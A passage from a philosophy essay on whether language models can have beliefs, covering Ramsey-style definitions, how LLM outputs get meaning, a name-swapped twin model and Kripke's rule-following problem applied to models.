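This is the Ramsey sentence of the theory, and it means that there are two states related to the training texts, the inputs, the output and each other in the way described. The definition of the belief follows from it. For any model M,

M believes that Paris is the capital of France if and only if ∃x₁ ∃x₂ (T[x₁, x₂] and M is in x₁).

Replacing the last x₁ with x₂ gives the definition of the aim. Lewis also requires that only one pair of states fit the theory, which a theory this small could not guarantee.

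The right-hand side of the definition contains neither "belief" nor "aim". It refers to the aim as x₂ and identifies it by what causes it and what it helps to cause, without stating what it is an aim to do. A model that misleads is no longer a counterexample, because we can add a third state, x₃, which the instruction "Mislead the user" tends to cause and which, together with x₁, tends to produce "Lyon".

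The definition still contains the words for training texts, inputs and outputs, along with "tends to cause" and the logical vocabulary. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* likewise describes Lewis's version of functionalism as eliminating mental terms from the definitions but not the terms for inputs and outputs. The sentence "Paris is the capital of France" also appears in the example, but only as a quoted string in the training data. The definition does not depend on what the string means, although a more realistic theory may have to describe outputs by their meaning.

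Lewis allowed some circular definitions. He thought that "red" and "sensation of red" might each be correctly defined in terms of the other, even though nobody could learn both words from those definitions alone. A Ramsey definition does more, because someone who understood strings and causes but had never heard of beliefs could follow it. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), Lewis called the method a vindication of theoretical terms, because defining them shows that there is no good reason to want to do without them. A dispositionalist who adopts the method can therefore keep talking about beliefs.

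### What the variables stand for in a trained network

Philosophers have generally supposed that only functionalists can use this method, because the variables stand for internal states and behaviourists do not accept internal mental states. Schlosser replies that the variables can stand for the causal bases of dispositions to behave. The causal basis of a disposition is the property that combines with the trigger to produce the manifestation, such as the molecular structure of a fragile glass. It may belong to only part of the object, as when a wine glass is fragile but its thick base is not.

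Causal bases can also interfere with each other. Someone who is disposed to fall asleep when tired may stay awake after too much coffee, because the bases of two dispositions interact in her body. Similarly, the basis of a belief about Paris and the basis of an aim to mislead could together produce the answer "Lyon". Schlosser thinks that earlier writers missed this solution because they treated each disposition as a conditional about the whole person, which left out the internal states that could interact.

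His examples are people and glasses, and it is not obvious what the causal bases would be in a language model. If the basis of each disposition were the complete set of weights, all the model's dispositions would have the same basis, and there would be no separate bases to interact. The weights also stay the same whether the user writes "Answer accurately" or "Mislead the user". Only the text in the context window and the numbers that the network computes from it to produce an output change. The basis of an aim that comes from an instruction must therefore lie at least partly in those numbers, and the basis of a belief acquired in training must lie at least partly in the weights.

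Schlosser's solution requires the belief to correspond to some narrower property of the weights, one that helps explain the replies about the French capital in particular. He points out that the composition of a person's toes does not explain why she falls asleep when tired, and presumably much of a network is equally irrelevant to Paris. Whether a network has such a property is an empirical matter. Suppose that two models compute the same function *f* from strings to probabilities, but only one of them contains separate states that fit the theory. On Schlosser's version, only that model has the belief. This is awkward for anyone who liked the dispositional theory because it defined belief by what a model would do rather than what it is made of.

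Schlosser rejects behaviourism for a different reason, which concerns the content of desires and intentions. Someone who has just formed the intention to move to another town, or to do a master's degree in law, may have no idea yet how to do it. He argues that no particular type of behaviour corresponds to such an intention, and that Ramsey sentences cannot help, because the person may not yet have any beliefs about the means for these sentences to refer to. He concludes that the intention must involve a mental representation of the goal.

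A dispositionalist could answer that she is already disposed to take whatever steps she later finds would get her to another town. This seems right, but those steps may include ringing an estate agent, applying for a job and selling a piano, which have in common only that they lead to the goal. So we have to mention the goal to describe the disposition, just as Stalnaker mentions P when he defines the desire that P. Schlosser's own solution has the same difficulty, because it assumes that the representation is of moving to another town.

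### Beliefs about beliefs

Some attitudes are about attitudes. The aim of informing the user, for example, is roughly the aim that the user should come to believe something true. The small theory does not show this because it treats "the aim of informing the user" as a single name. In *The Self-Consciousness Argument*, Bealer argues that Ramsey definitions give such attitudes the wrong contents.

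He treats thinking as a relation between a thinker and a proposition. A complete theory of the mind would include a principle about introspection, which he calls the Self-intimation Principle: if a person is thinking something and introspects, she will think that she is thinking something. The method replaces the verb "think" with the same variable, R, each time it occurs:

If she bears R to something and introspects, she will bear R to the proposition that she bears R to something.

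The value of R has to be whatever relation plays the role of thinking in a given creature. In humans, this is presumably a physical relation involving neurons. The definition then implies that when a person reflects that she is thinking something, the content of her thought is that she stands in this physical relation to something. But functionalists deny that thinking is the same thing as any one physical relation, since they hold that creatures without neurons could think too. So the definition gives her thought the wrong content.

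Bealer imagines a creature with a different physical make-up that also notices that it is thinking something. The person and the creature should both be able to infer, and agree, that someone is thinking something. If the Ramsey definitions were right, they could not agree, because their thoughts would be about different physical relations. The small theory would have the same problem if it spelled out the content of the aim. The variable for the model's own state would replace "believe", so a model that aimed to inform a human user would be trying to put her into a state of an artificial neural network.

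Functionalists could leave the inner "thinking" as it is and replace only the others. The definition of thinking would then be circular, because it would contain the word "thinking". Bealer presents the two outcomes as a dilemma.

One reply is that the method should not replace a word inside a "that" clause with a variable, because a person can think that the smartest spy is a spy without thinking that any particular person is a spy. Bealer responds that the variable in his argument replaces a predicate, not a description of an individual. If someone thinks that she hurts, it follows that there is some property she thinks she has. He also gives a version of the argument without a "that" clause, in which someone who is in pain and introspects attributes to herself the property of being in pain.

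Functionalists who believe in a language of thought might say that the inner "thinking" is just a word in that language. Bealer objects that they then have to say what the word refers to, and that it refers to thinking, the relation they set out to define.

His argument is a serious objection to the claim that the method can define every mental state. It is less of a problem for defining the belief that Paris is the capital of France, because the content of that belief mentions no attitudes. The dispositionalist still has to pair the belief with an aim, but can choose one that is not about anybody's mind, such as the travel assistant's aim that the user should reach the French capital. The argument is a bigger problem for defining lying or deception, because those involve an intention about what someone else will believe. Bealer's own solution is to let the variable stand for the relation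 of thinking itself, and not for the physical relation that realises it. He thinks such definitions may be correct but do not reduce thinking to anything else.

### Propositions as labels

The small theory used "the belief that Paris is the capital of France" as one indivisible name. A full theory built on the same plan would need a new name, and new clauses, for every proposition that a model could believe. Lewis considers this problem in a footnote and answers that there is only one state of belief. It is a relation between people and propositions, in the way that temperature in degrees centigrade is a relation between objects and numbers. The theory can then generalise over propositions. One of its clauses might be that, for all p and q,

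if M believes that p, and M believes that if p then q, then M tends to believe that q.

After the rewriting, this becomes

if M bears R to p, and M bears R to the proposition that if p then q, then M tends to bear R to q.

The theory no longer uses the word "believes", but it still uses the propositions p and q. A critic can object that it was supposed to explain what makes a state a belief that p, yet it mentions propositions in every clause.

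The comparison with temperature suggests a reply. A physicist who records that a room is at 20 degrees uses the number 20 without supposing that the number is in the room or affects anything there. The numbers are labels, useful because their order matches the order of objects from colder to hotter. Propositions could label belief states in a similar way, with the logical relations between propositions matching the causal relations between the states. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" implies "Paris is in France", and a model in the state labelled with the first proposition would tend to enter the state labelled with the second. Using a proposition as a label in this way does not assume that the state already has that proposition as its content.

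This is a good answer to the charge that any mention of a proposition makes the theory circular, but belief labels, unlike temperature labels, are not a matter of convention. A room at 20 degrees centigrade is at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and neither number is more correct. But someone who labelled the model's state "Lyon is the capital of France" would be wrong about the model, not just using another scale. Some fact must make "Paris is the capital of France" the right label, and a theory that uses propositions only as labels does not explain what that fact is.

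The functionalist will probably say that the fact in question is the state's causal role. In *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism*, Aydede (1993) argues that a state's narrow causal role cannot determine which content the state has. This role covers the state's connections with stimuli at the surface of the body, with behaviour and with other internal states. For a text-only model, the corresponding role would consist of connections among input strings, output strings and the states between them. If Aydede is right, the labels could fit the whole role and still be wrong.

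A theory that generalises over propositions must also describe outputs differently. The small theory could list the string "Paris", but a theory of every belief that a model might have cannot list a string for each proposition. The natural clause is that, for all p, a model that believes that p and aims to inform will tend, when asked whether p, to output a sentence that means that p. Because "means that p" describes an output, Lewis's method leaves it unchanged.

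Chisholm, Geach and Putnam objected that a definition of belief by behaviour has to mention desires and other beliefs. Lewis's method answers this objection, at least for beliefs and desires that are not about attitudes. Schlosser shows that a dispositionalist can use the method too, provided the dispositions have causal bases of the right kind. Premise 3 of the circularity argument therefore cannot rest on the content of a model's other mental states alone.

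## Whether the outputs are strings or statements

Lewis's method leaves the description of outputs unchanged, so a dispositionalist who wants to ground the content of a model's beliefs needs to describe its outputs without mentioning what they mean.

### Block's problem with inputs and outputs

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block used "liberalism" for the mistake of ascribing mental properties to things that lack them. Functionalists had accused behaviourists of liberalism, and Block argued that functionalism has the same fault. The opposite mistake, chauvinism, is to deny mental properties to things that have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the theory that each type of mental state is identical with a type of neural state. That theory seems to imply that creatures with brains unlike ours cannot share our beliefs, however similarly they behave.

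Functionalists avoid this kind of chauvinism by allowing inner states to be made of anything. But they still have to choose how to describe inputs and outputs, and Block argued that this choice brings back both mistakes. If outputs are movements of arms and legs, a believer without limbs has no outputs. If anything with the right place in a pattern of causes and effects can be an output, too many things count as having minds. Block's example is the economy of Bolivia. Someone rich enough to control it might arrange the flows of money to match the pattern of a person's inputs, inner states and outputs, and the theory would then imply that the economy has that person's mental states.

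We face the same choice in describing a language model's outputs. We could describe them as voltages in a data centre, but then the same model would have different outputs on different chips. We could describe them as token numbers, but two companies may number their tokens differently. Strings of characters are a better choice, although a theory that required the string "Paris is the capital of France" would exclude a believer that produced only French. A more abstract description would mention only the pattern that connects inputs with outputs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, point out that the type of network behind language models also works on images, brain scans and proteins. If the pattern were all that mattered, a network that produced sequences of amino acids could believe that Paris is the capital of France, as long as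 its sequences stood in the right relations to each other.

Describing the model as saying that Paris is the capital of France avoids both mistakes. A dispositionalist about language models therefore faces a dilemma. If the outputs are strings, nothing yet connects them with the proposition that Paris is the capital, but if they are statements of that proposition, the account has already assumed that they have content.

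### Strings that say the same thing

A model could say that Paris is the capital of France with any of these outputs:

- "Paris is the capital of France."
- "It's Paris", after the question of what the capital of France is.
- "La capitale de la France est Paris."
- "法国的首都是巴黎。"
- "Yes", after the question of whether Paris is the capital of France.
- "No", after the question of whether France has any capital other than Paris.

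The Chinese sentence shares no letters with the English one, and "Yes" and "No" are normally opposites. "Yes" belongs on the list only after certain questions, so the list must pair inputs with outputs. A model has a fixed vocabulary and a limit on the length of its text, so a dispositionalist could correctly point out that there are only finitely many pairs and a complete list exists. But we would need to know what the strings mean to compile it. Someone who saw only the finished list and knew none of the languages would not know why those pairs were on it.

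Engineers meet this problem when they try to measure how uncertain a model is. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) sets out the best-known method. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over a set of possibilities. Suppose one model answers the question about the French capital with "Paris" half the time, "It's Paris" 30 per cent of the time and "The capital is Paris" 20 per cent of the time. A second model answers "Paris", "Lyon" and "Marseille" with the same probabilities. The entropy over strings is about 1.03 for both models (using natural logarithms), although the first gives the same answer every time and the second appears to be guessing.

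The method of Farquhar and colleagues groups the answers by meaning and measures the entropy over the groups. If P(c) is the total probability of the strings in group c, then

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) log P(c),

where the sum runs over all the groups. The first model has one group with probability 1, so its semantic entropy is 0. The second has three groups, so its semantic entropy is still 1.03.

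The method samples several answers and groups two together if another language model judges that each entails the other in the context of the question. Nikitin and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, replaced these all-or-nothing groups with degrees of similarity in meaning. Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, estimated semantic entropy from the network's internal activations for a single answer, without sampling several. But they trained the estimator on scores that came from comparing answers by meaning, so it also depends on a judge of meaning. This dependence is not a defect in a tool for catching errors, but someone trying to ground content still has to explain what gives the answers the meanings that the judge compares.

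We might use the model itself to decide whether two strings are equivalent. Asking it whether "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" mean the same would only produce another string to interpret. A more promising idea is to use the function *f* directly, and count two strings as equivalent if replacing one with the other in the input makes no important difference to the model's later outputs. This test has trouble with translations, because a model that reads a French sentence may reply in French, and we would need to know already that its French outputs were equivalent to the English ones. A dispositionalist could try to define all the equivalences together, as Lewis did with mental terms.

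Suppose this works, and the strings on the list form one class because of how the model uses them. That would explain, without mentioning meaning, why the strings belong together, but not why the class corresponds to the proposition that Paris is the capital of France.

### A twin that answers "Lyon"

Suppose we exchange "Paris" and "Lyon" throughout a model's training text, along with related words such as "Parisian" and the two cities' names in other languages. The new text places the Louvre in Lyon and Lyon on the Seine. We then train a twin model on this text.

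The model's vocabulary is a table that pairs each token with a number, and the network works only with the numbers. Suppose that "Paris" is number 7 and "Lyon" is number 12, and that we exchange these entries too. In the twin's table, "Lyon" is 7 and "Paris" is 12. The exchanged text, read through the exchanged table, gives exactly the same sequence of numbers as the original text read through the original table. If training starts from the same weights and proceeds in the same order, it will produce the same network. (This assumes that each word affected is a single token.)

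The only difference between the two models is in the tables. Let σ(s) be the string s with the names exchanged. Then for any input s and reply r,

P_twin(σ(r) | σ(s)) = P(r | s).

The question "What is the capital of France?" contains neither name, so swapping the names doesn't change it. The twin therefore answers "Lyon" exactly as often as the original answers "Paris". It is just as consistent, and it draws the corresponding conclusions. If we described the two models' dispositions without mentioning particular strings, the descriptions would be the same.

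The twin might believe that Lyon is the capital of France, in which case it is wrong about this and much else. Or it might believe that Paris is the capital, and use "Lyon" as its name for Paris. Or nothing may determine which of these it believes. The models output different strings, "Paris" and "Lyon", but we can infer what they believe from this difference only if we know what the strings mean when these models output them.

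The twin's training text could have come about in two ways. In the first, people who call Paris "Lyon" and Lyon "Paris" wrote it, and they wrote about France as truthfully as we do. It seems natural to say that a model trained on their text believes that Paris is the capital of France. In the second, a programmer used search-and-replace to swap the names in ordinary English text, and the model's users are ordinary English speakers. Here it is more tempting to say that the model believes Lyon is the capital. The text, the table and the weights are the same in both cases, so the two models have the same function *f*. If their beliefs differ, the difference must come from something outside *f*.

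A dispositionalist who accepts Stalnaker's definition can reply that the models differ in what their outputs tend to bring about. "Take the train to Lyon" would send the first model's users to the French capital and the second model's users to the wrong city. This reply distinguishes the two cases without treating the outputs as statements. But the users go to different cities because they understand "Lyon" differently, so the difference comes from the users' language.

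Another reply is that a word's meaning just is its role in reasoning. This view, conceptual role semantics, is most plausible for logical words. On this view, to mean *and* by "and" is to be disposed to infer "A and B" from "A" together with "B", and to infer each of "A" and "B" from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant for the sake of argument that a model conforms to these rules, but answer that an electrical circuit can have the same structure, for instance if its output is on exactly when both inputs are on. The circuit's two values could equally be bright and dim, or high and low voltage. Having the structure makes something mean *and* only if the items it connects already express propositions. The twin raises a similar problem for names, since "Lyon" has the same role in the twin as "Paris" has in the original.

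### Whether the outputs mean anything in English

The easiest way to distinguish the original from the twin is to say that "Paris" is an English name for Paris. A dispositionalist could then describe the model's outputs as statements without first assuming anything about the model's mind, because English speakers gave the words their meanings. This works only if the model's outputs count as English.

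Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that they do. Their argument has two premises:

1. A speaker must have certain intentions for an expression to have a literal meaning when she uses it.
2. Large language models cannot plausibly have intentions of the right kind.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the models' outputs are meaningless. To support their first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something in a window and says that a bat is stuck there. She takes it for the flying mammal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Her listeners would naturally interpret her as talking about the equipment, and if that interpretation were right, she would have said something true. But they think most people would judge what she said to be false, and they infer that her intention helped determine what "bat" meant.

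They extend the point to words that seem unambiguous. Marks and sounds have no meaning on their own, and people could have used the same ones to mean endlessly many other things. The conventions that apply on a given occasion depend on the speaker. In Canadian English a boot is footwear, but in British English it can also be the storage space at the back of a car. A speaker's intention determines which variety she is speaking. She has this intention if one of her concepts corresponds to the word and explains her use of it, even if she does not consciously think about it.

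Hattiangadi and Schoubye base their case for the second premise on how models process text. A token need not be a unit of meaning. A model gives "bat" the same initial vector (a list of numbers that represents the token) whether the text is about mammals or cricket. Training rewards only the prediction of tokens, so any implicit beliefs a model had would be about statistical relations between tokens. When Sita explains how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she relies on memories of the neighbourhood and the subway. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a model has no such memories.

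These considerations vary in strength. The inference from what training rewards to what a model can represent resembles the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner describe. The point about "bat" applies only to the start of the computation. Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that a model then computes a different vector for each occurrence of a word, depending on the surrounding text. Training pushes the vectors for "racket" in one direction near words like "tennis" and "serve", and in another near "din" and "banging". Stone and Stojnić cite strong evidence that models distinguish fine-grained word senses this way. This removes one reason to think that a model could not intend anything, though it does not show that a model does.

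Hattiangadi and Schoubye also explain why the outputs seem meaningful. If an ant's trail happened to look like an English sentence about a bat, an English speaker would automatically read it as one, while agreeing that the ant had not said anything. They call the meaning a reader supplies in this way "ersatz meaning". It can be useful, because someone who reads a chatbot's reply about bats and flight as a claim about mammals may learn something true.

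The first premise is a problem for the dispositionalist even if the second is false. Suppose that a model's output means that Paris is the capital of France because the model intends it to mean that. The content of the intention would then explain the meaning of the output, so it would be circular for the dispositionalist to explain the content of the model's attitudes by the meaning of its outputs. Appealing to the English meaning of the outputs avoids this circle only if they can have that meaning independently of what the model intends.

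### Meaning without intentions

Stone and Stojnić argue that when a chatbot answers a question about Spain with "Madrid is the capital of Spain", its output can be a meaningful English sentence and not only a string. They set out three claims that cannot all be true: chatbots' outputs are meaningful, outputs are meaningful only if communicative intentions lie behind them, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the third, because they regard ChatGPT as a full linguistic and cognitive agent. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, for human speakers as well as chatbots.

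Their evidence includes slips of the tongue. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may say "rats" by accident. What she said is still false, and she would lose the point in a quiz. In another example, a doctor texts a nurse not to forget the test at 4pm, but meant to send the message to a child. If the nurse carries out a test at that time, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the instructions.

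Stone and Stojnić argue that the process that produces an utterance determines which words it contains. In psychologists' models of speech, a concept activates an item in the speaker's mental lexicon. The activation spreads to related items, and the most active one shapes what the speaker says, so a person who means to say "racket" may say "bat". On Stone and Stojnić's account, an item's history determines which word it is. "Racket" in the sporting sense goes back through French to Arabic, while "racket" meaning noise arose separately in Middle English. They argue that a language model, unlike wind and waves, acquires items with this sort of history from text and selects among them when it produces output. They compare the model to a chess program, whose outputs count as chess moves even though the program does not intentionally follow the rules.

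This account can also explain the example of Sita and the bat. She selected the word for the mammal, which may be why she said something false, whatever she intended. But slips of the tongue are mistakes by people who usually mean what they say. These slips show that a particular utterance can have its ordinary meaning without a matching intention, but not that a language could have meanings if nobody ever intended anything. The dispositionalist needs only the first, weaker conclusion, since plenty of people speak English with intentions.

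Short answers such as "It's Paris" present a further difficulty because their content depends on context. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." "She" could refer to either woman, and they think only the speaker's intention could determine which. Stone and Stojnić reply that rules of language fix what a pronoun refers to. In one of their examples, a speaker says that Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and that George W. Bush "absolutely worships her". Listeners take "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan because it occupies the same place in its clause as his name does. They do so even though Thatcher would make more sense, and even if the speaker then explains that she meant Thatcher. If Stone and Stojnić are right, the rules of English can determine the content of "It's Paris" after a question about France.

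Stone and Stojnić leave open whether the chatbot itself means, by its output, that Madrid is the capital. They think even a program that combined passages from a database could produce meaningful output. So the fact that an output is meaningful doesn't show that the system believes its content.

### Inherited meaning and invented names

Some meaningful text comes from machines that plainly have no beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give the example of a photocopied page from a biography of Shakespeare. The copy refers to Shakespeare because of its causal connection with what the biographer wrote, even if the page blew into the machine by accident. They call this derivative meaning, and reserve basic meaning for words that come directly from an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions.

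Language models produce sentences that nobody has written before, so copying alone cannot explain how their outputs have meaning. Lederman and Mahowald approach the question through simpler programs. A program that copies single words at random from a body of text can produce "Shakespeare", and the word will refer to the poet. If it happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word would have a meaning but the sentence would not, because the words came together by chance. A program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names from its data might output "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the sentence takes its structure as well as its words from existing text.

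Lederman and Mahowald propose that, for language models, the inherited structure comes from a property they call intelligibility. A string is intelligible in English if someone could understand it by the conventions of English. A model trained on intelligible text reliably produces intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. They take this as evidence that the output is intelligible because the training text was. The model's sentences can then have derivative meaning even when they are new.

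Hattiangadi and Schoubye object with a case that resembles the twin. They imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If English* text had the same statistics as English text, a model trained on it would plausibly end up with the same weights and outputs as a model trained on English. They conclude that a model responds to statistical patterns, not to intelligibility. It is hard to see why people who meant such different things would write text with the same statistics. The twin avoids this difficulty, because truthful people who had swapped two names would write exactly the twin's text.

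The objection shows that a model cannot detect which of two languages its training text is in, but neither can a photocopier. It would make the same marks from an English* page as from an identical English page, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies usually preserve the meaning of the original. If a model's outputs inherit their meaning, we should expect identical models trained on English and English* to produce identical strings with different meanings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a stronger argument when they say that a copier preserves meaning by leaving the text largely unaltered. Lederman and Mahowald have to defend the claim that a model can also preserve meaning, even though it rearranges text so thoroughly.

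By inheritance, the twin's "Lyon" clearly refers to Paris if people who call Paris "Lyon" wrote the training text. The search-and-replace version is less clear. Each "Lyon" in that text replaced an author's "Paris", so its history leads back to Paris, but the model's users will read "Lyon" as the name of Lyon.

Lederman and Mahowald raise a different problem for their own account. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for them and describe their life. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, took part in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it cannot have inherited this reference from the training text if nobody there used the name for him. In another case, which they consider more powerful, a model draws a new picture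 out of typed characters, names parts of it and uses those names to describe it. Nobody could have referred to the parts before the model drew them.

Lederman and Mahowald look for human intentions that could give the new names their reference. These might be the intentions of the people who rated the model's replies during training, but models without this training also produce apparently meaningful text. They might instead be those of the model's creators. However, one team might build a model to measure the probabilities of sentences while another built the same model as a chatbot, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred to anything. The user who wrote the prompt may have had the right intention, but the reply would seem just as meaningful if a random process had generated the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald consider the reader's intentions the most promising source, but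 readers can also learn from things that have no linguistic meaning. If frogs evolved to make a noise like "rain" on the nights before it rained, we could use the noise to predict the weather, but the frogs would not be speaking English.

Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationists can solve the problem easily. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. If a language model meets this condition, it can introduce a name as people do, by intending to refer to someone with it. Lederman and Mahowald take novel reference as some evidence that models have attitudes in this sense.

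Stone and Stojnić do not think that an intention is necessary here. Suppose a friend plays the same game and gives a similar description of Marion Starlight, but is thinking of Paul Barras and has muddled the history. Stone and Stojnić hold that the text is still about Robespierre, because he is the one it fits. This is plausible for a name that comes with so much description, and it does not require attributing any attitudes to the model. But it relies on words such as "monarchy" and "executed" already having meanings. Suppose a model invents the name "Velmora" for the French capital and outputs "Velmora stands on the Seine". The new name can refer to Paris because the other words already have meanings, which would not be the case if the model had invented every word.

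### Whether borrowing is circular

If the outputs have their English meanings, a dispositionalist can describe a model as disposed to output sentences that mean, in English, that Paris is the capital of France. This description mentions content, but the content belongs to public sentences, not to the model's mental states. Whether the account is circular depends on where English gets its meanings. On the view that goes back to Paul Grice, linguistic meaning ultimately comes from what speakers intend, so human attitudes explain what English sentences mean, and those meanings help explain what the model believes. This would be circular only if the human attitudes depended on the model's beliefs, but English speakers had beliefs long before language models existed.

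So borrowing meaning from English need not be circular, but the explanation of the model's beliefs is incomplete until someone explains the content of human attitudes in some other way. The model's content would be derived, meaning that the model has it because other thinkers and speakers gave it that content. Its dispositions would also be only part of the explanation. The two versions of the twin have the same function *f*, so if their beliefs differ, the surrounding language or the origin of the text must account for the difference.

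Even if English determines which proposition a sentence expresses, the model's dispositions could still determine whether it believes that proposition. A photocopier reproduces the sentence about Paris and believes nothing, whereas a model that produces the sentence may also meet Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief*. Those conditions mention the content of text, which is legitimate if English can supply that content.

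The division may break down when a model uses a word in an unusual way. In the search-and-replace version, the twin applies "Lyon" to a city on the Seine that contains the Louvre. If the word has its ordinary meaning, the twin has many false beliefs about Lyon, but the way the twin uses it suggests true beliefs about Paris. When a person uses a word oddly, we sometimes conclude that they are mistaken about the world and sometimes that they are mistaken about the word. A theory that borrows content from English needs a way to choose between these interpretations, and the fact that "Lyon" is an English name for Lyon does not provide one.

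Human beliefs may depend on a public language too. Most people who believe that Robespierre was a revolutionary know of him only through other people's words. In *Is Mental Content Prior to Linguistic Meaning?*, Jeff Speaks (2006) makes a stronger case against the view that public language gets its meaning from the contents of thought. He argues that this view requires something much like Stalnaker's theory in *Inquiry* to be true, and that Stalnaker's theory is false. If he is right, we can't deny that a model's beliefs are real just because they depend on English, since many of ours depend on a language too.

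This reply works against anyone who thinks that real beliefs can't depend at all on a public language, but it is less helpful to a dispositionalist who wants to ground content. The borrowing avoided circularity because attitudes that came before English could fully explain its meaning. If human attitudes get their content partly from language, that explanation is no longer available. And if Stalnaker's theory is false of people, its definitions can't provide the independent account of human content that the borrowing needs.

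People's beliefs also depend less on language for their content. A small child can look for a toy under the sofa before she knows the word "sofa", so her dispositions connect her with sofas independently of English. A text-only model has only dispositions to produce strings, so it would have to get the content of all its beliefs from language.

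## Mistakes, role play and normal conditions

If a model outputs "Lyon" in a story about France moving its capital, a dispositionalist will want to discount the output because the conditions were not normal. She then has to say which conditions are normal without relying on what anything means.

The debate about whether anyone can do this grew out of Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke asked what makes it true that someone means one thing by a word rather than another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), his challenge covers the contents of thoughts as well as the meanings of words, so it applies to beliefs.

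### Plus and quus

Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, sets out Kripke's example. Suppose that you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and you now work out 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic asks why you are so sure that you used to mean addition by "+" and not another function, called quus. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, defines it like this:

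x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All your past calculations fit both functions. For example, 56 + 56 and 56 ⊕ 56 are both 112. They differ once either number reaches 57, so 68 + 57 is 125 but 68 ⊕ 57 is 5. If you used to mean quus, you should now answer 5.

A dispositionalist can reply that you were disposed to answer "125" before anyone asked, so your dispositions distinguish plus from quus even though your past answers do not. Guardo, in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, reports something like a consensus that whether this reply succeeds depends on three arguments usually credited to Kripke.

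The first is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you are not disposed to give their sum. Your dispositions fit addition only as well as they fit a function that matches addition up to those numbers and then gives 5.

The second is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry when she is tired will answer 115 to 68 + 57. If her dispositions settle what she means by "+", she means a function that gives 115 when she is tired, and her answer is correct. *The Rule-Following Considerations* (Boghossian 1989) makes the same point about the word "horse". A person who calls horses "horse" may also be disposed to call some cows "horse" on a dark night. If the word means whatever she is disposed to apply it to, it means "horse or cow". The theory gives the word the wrong meaning and makes error impossible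 by definition.

Kripke's third argument is that meaning is normative. If you mean addition by "+", you should answer 125, whether or not you will. A disposition to answer 125 implies at most that you will. Similarly, a belief is correct only if it is true, but a tendency to output "Paris" does not by itself set any standard of correctness. Boghossian does not think this argument is decisive. He allows that a theory might meet it by identifying the dispositions a person would have when her mind was working properly, but it is difficult to identify them without mentioning content.

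### A model that loses a carry

Suppose a model adds correctly when both numbers have at most 12 digits, but drops any carry into the thirteenth digit when either number is longer. Asked for 1,600,000,000,000 + 1,700,000,000,000, it outputs 2,300,000,000,000 instead of 3,300,000,000,000. Let x ⊞ y be the ordinary sum when both numbers have at most 12 digits, and the sum without that carry otherwise.

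Most people would say that the model adds but makes a systematic mistake with long numbers. We could also say that it computes ⊞ and never makes a mistake. In Kripke's example, your disposition to answer "125" at least favoured addition over quus. Here the model's dispositions favour ⊞, which matches all its outputs.

The dispositionalist can reply that the model has other relevant dispositions. If a user showed it the calculation column by column, it might withdraw its answer and output the correct sum. This is a good reply, because it takes into account more of the function *f* than the model's first answers. But a model may also withdraw a correct answer when a user insists that the answer is wrong. We can count the first withdrawal as a correction and the second as giving in only because we understand what the user has written, and so know that the calculation is a reason to change the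 answer and the insistence is not.

The model also cannot correct itself about numbers too long to fit in its context window, the maximum length of text it can process. *f* has no value for these numbers, so the model's dispositions cannot favour addition over a function that differs from addition only for those numbers.

If every output counted toward what a model believes, the belief about France would change too. A model that outputs "Paris" to most users and "Lyon" to novelists would have the odd belief that the capital depends on who is asking, and the model would always be right.

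### Counting only some dispositions

The usual repair is to count only the dispositions that a subject has in normal or ideal conditions. Boghossian uses "M" for the property these dispositions share. All and only the dispositions to use an expression correctly must have M, and the description of M must not mention meaning or content. Among the proposals he discusses, Fred Dretske suggested counting the dispositions the subject had when first learning the expression, and others appeal to biological function.

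Boghossian argues that no proposal of this kind can succeed, because what we believe depends on what else we believe. His example is Neil, who sees a currawong (an Australian bird) and thinks it is a magpie. Neil may believe that magpies look like that, that the only birds nearby are magpies, or even that the Pope is always right and has said that this bird is a magpie. Given suitable background beliefs, almost anything could make Neil think he was looking at a magpie. Conditions in which only magpies had this effect would have to exclude all such beliefs, and there is no end to them. To exclude them, we would need to say which of Neil's states are beliefs and what their contents are, which is what the dispositional theory was supposed to explain.

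He also argues that we should not expect any conditions to guarantee that a person correctly judges an objective property such as shape. Perhaps nobody can be wrong about being in pain, but whether something is square does not depend on anyone's judgement. Which city is the capital of France also seems not to depend on what a particular model would output.

Background beliefs can affect a language model in the same way. Its context window might contain a news report that the French government has moved to Lyon, or a note that the user's company uses "Lyon" as a code name for Paris. Either would make "Lyon" a sensible output. Listing every normal input would not help, because we would have to understand the strings to compile the list, just as we would to list every way of saying that Paris is the capital.

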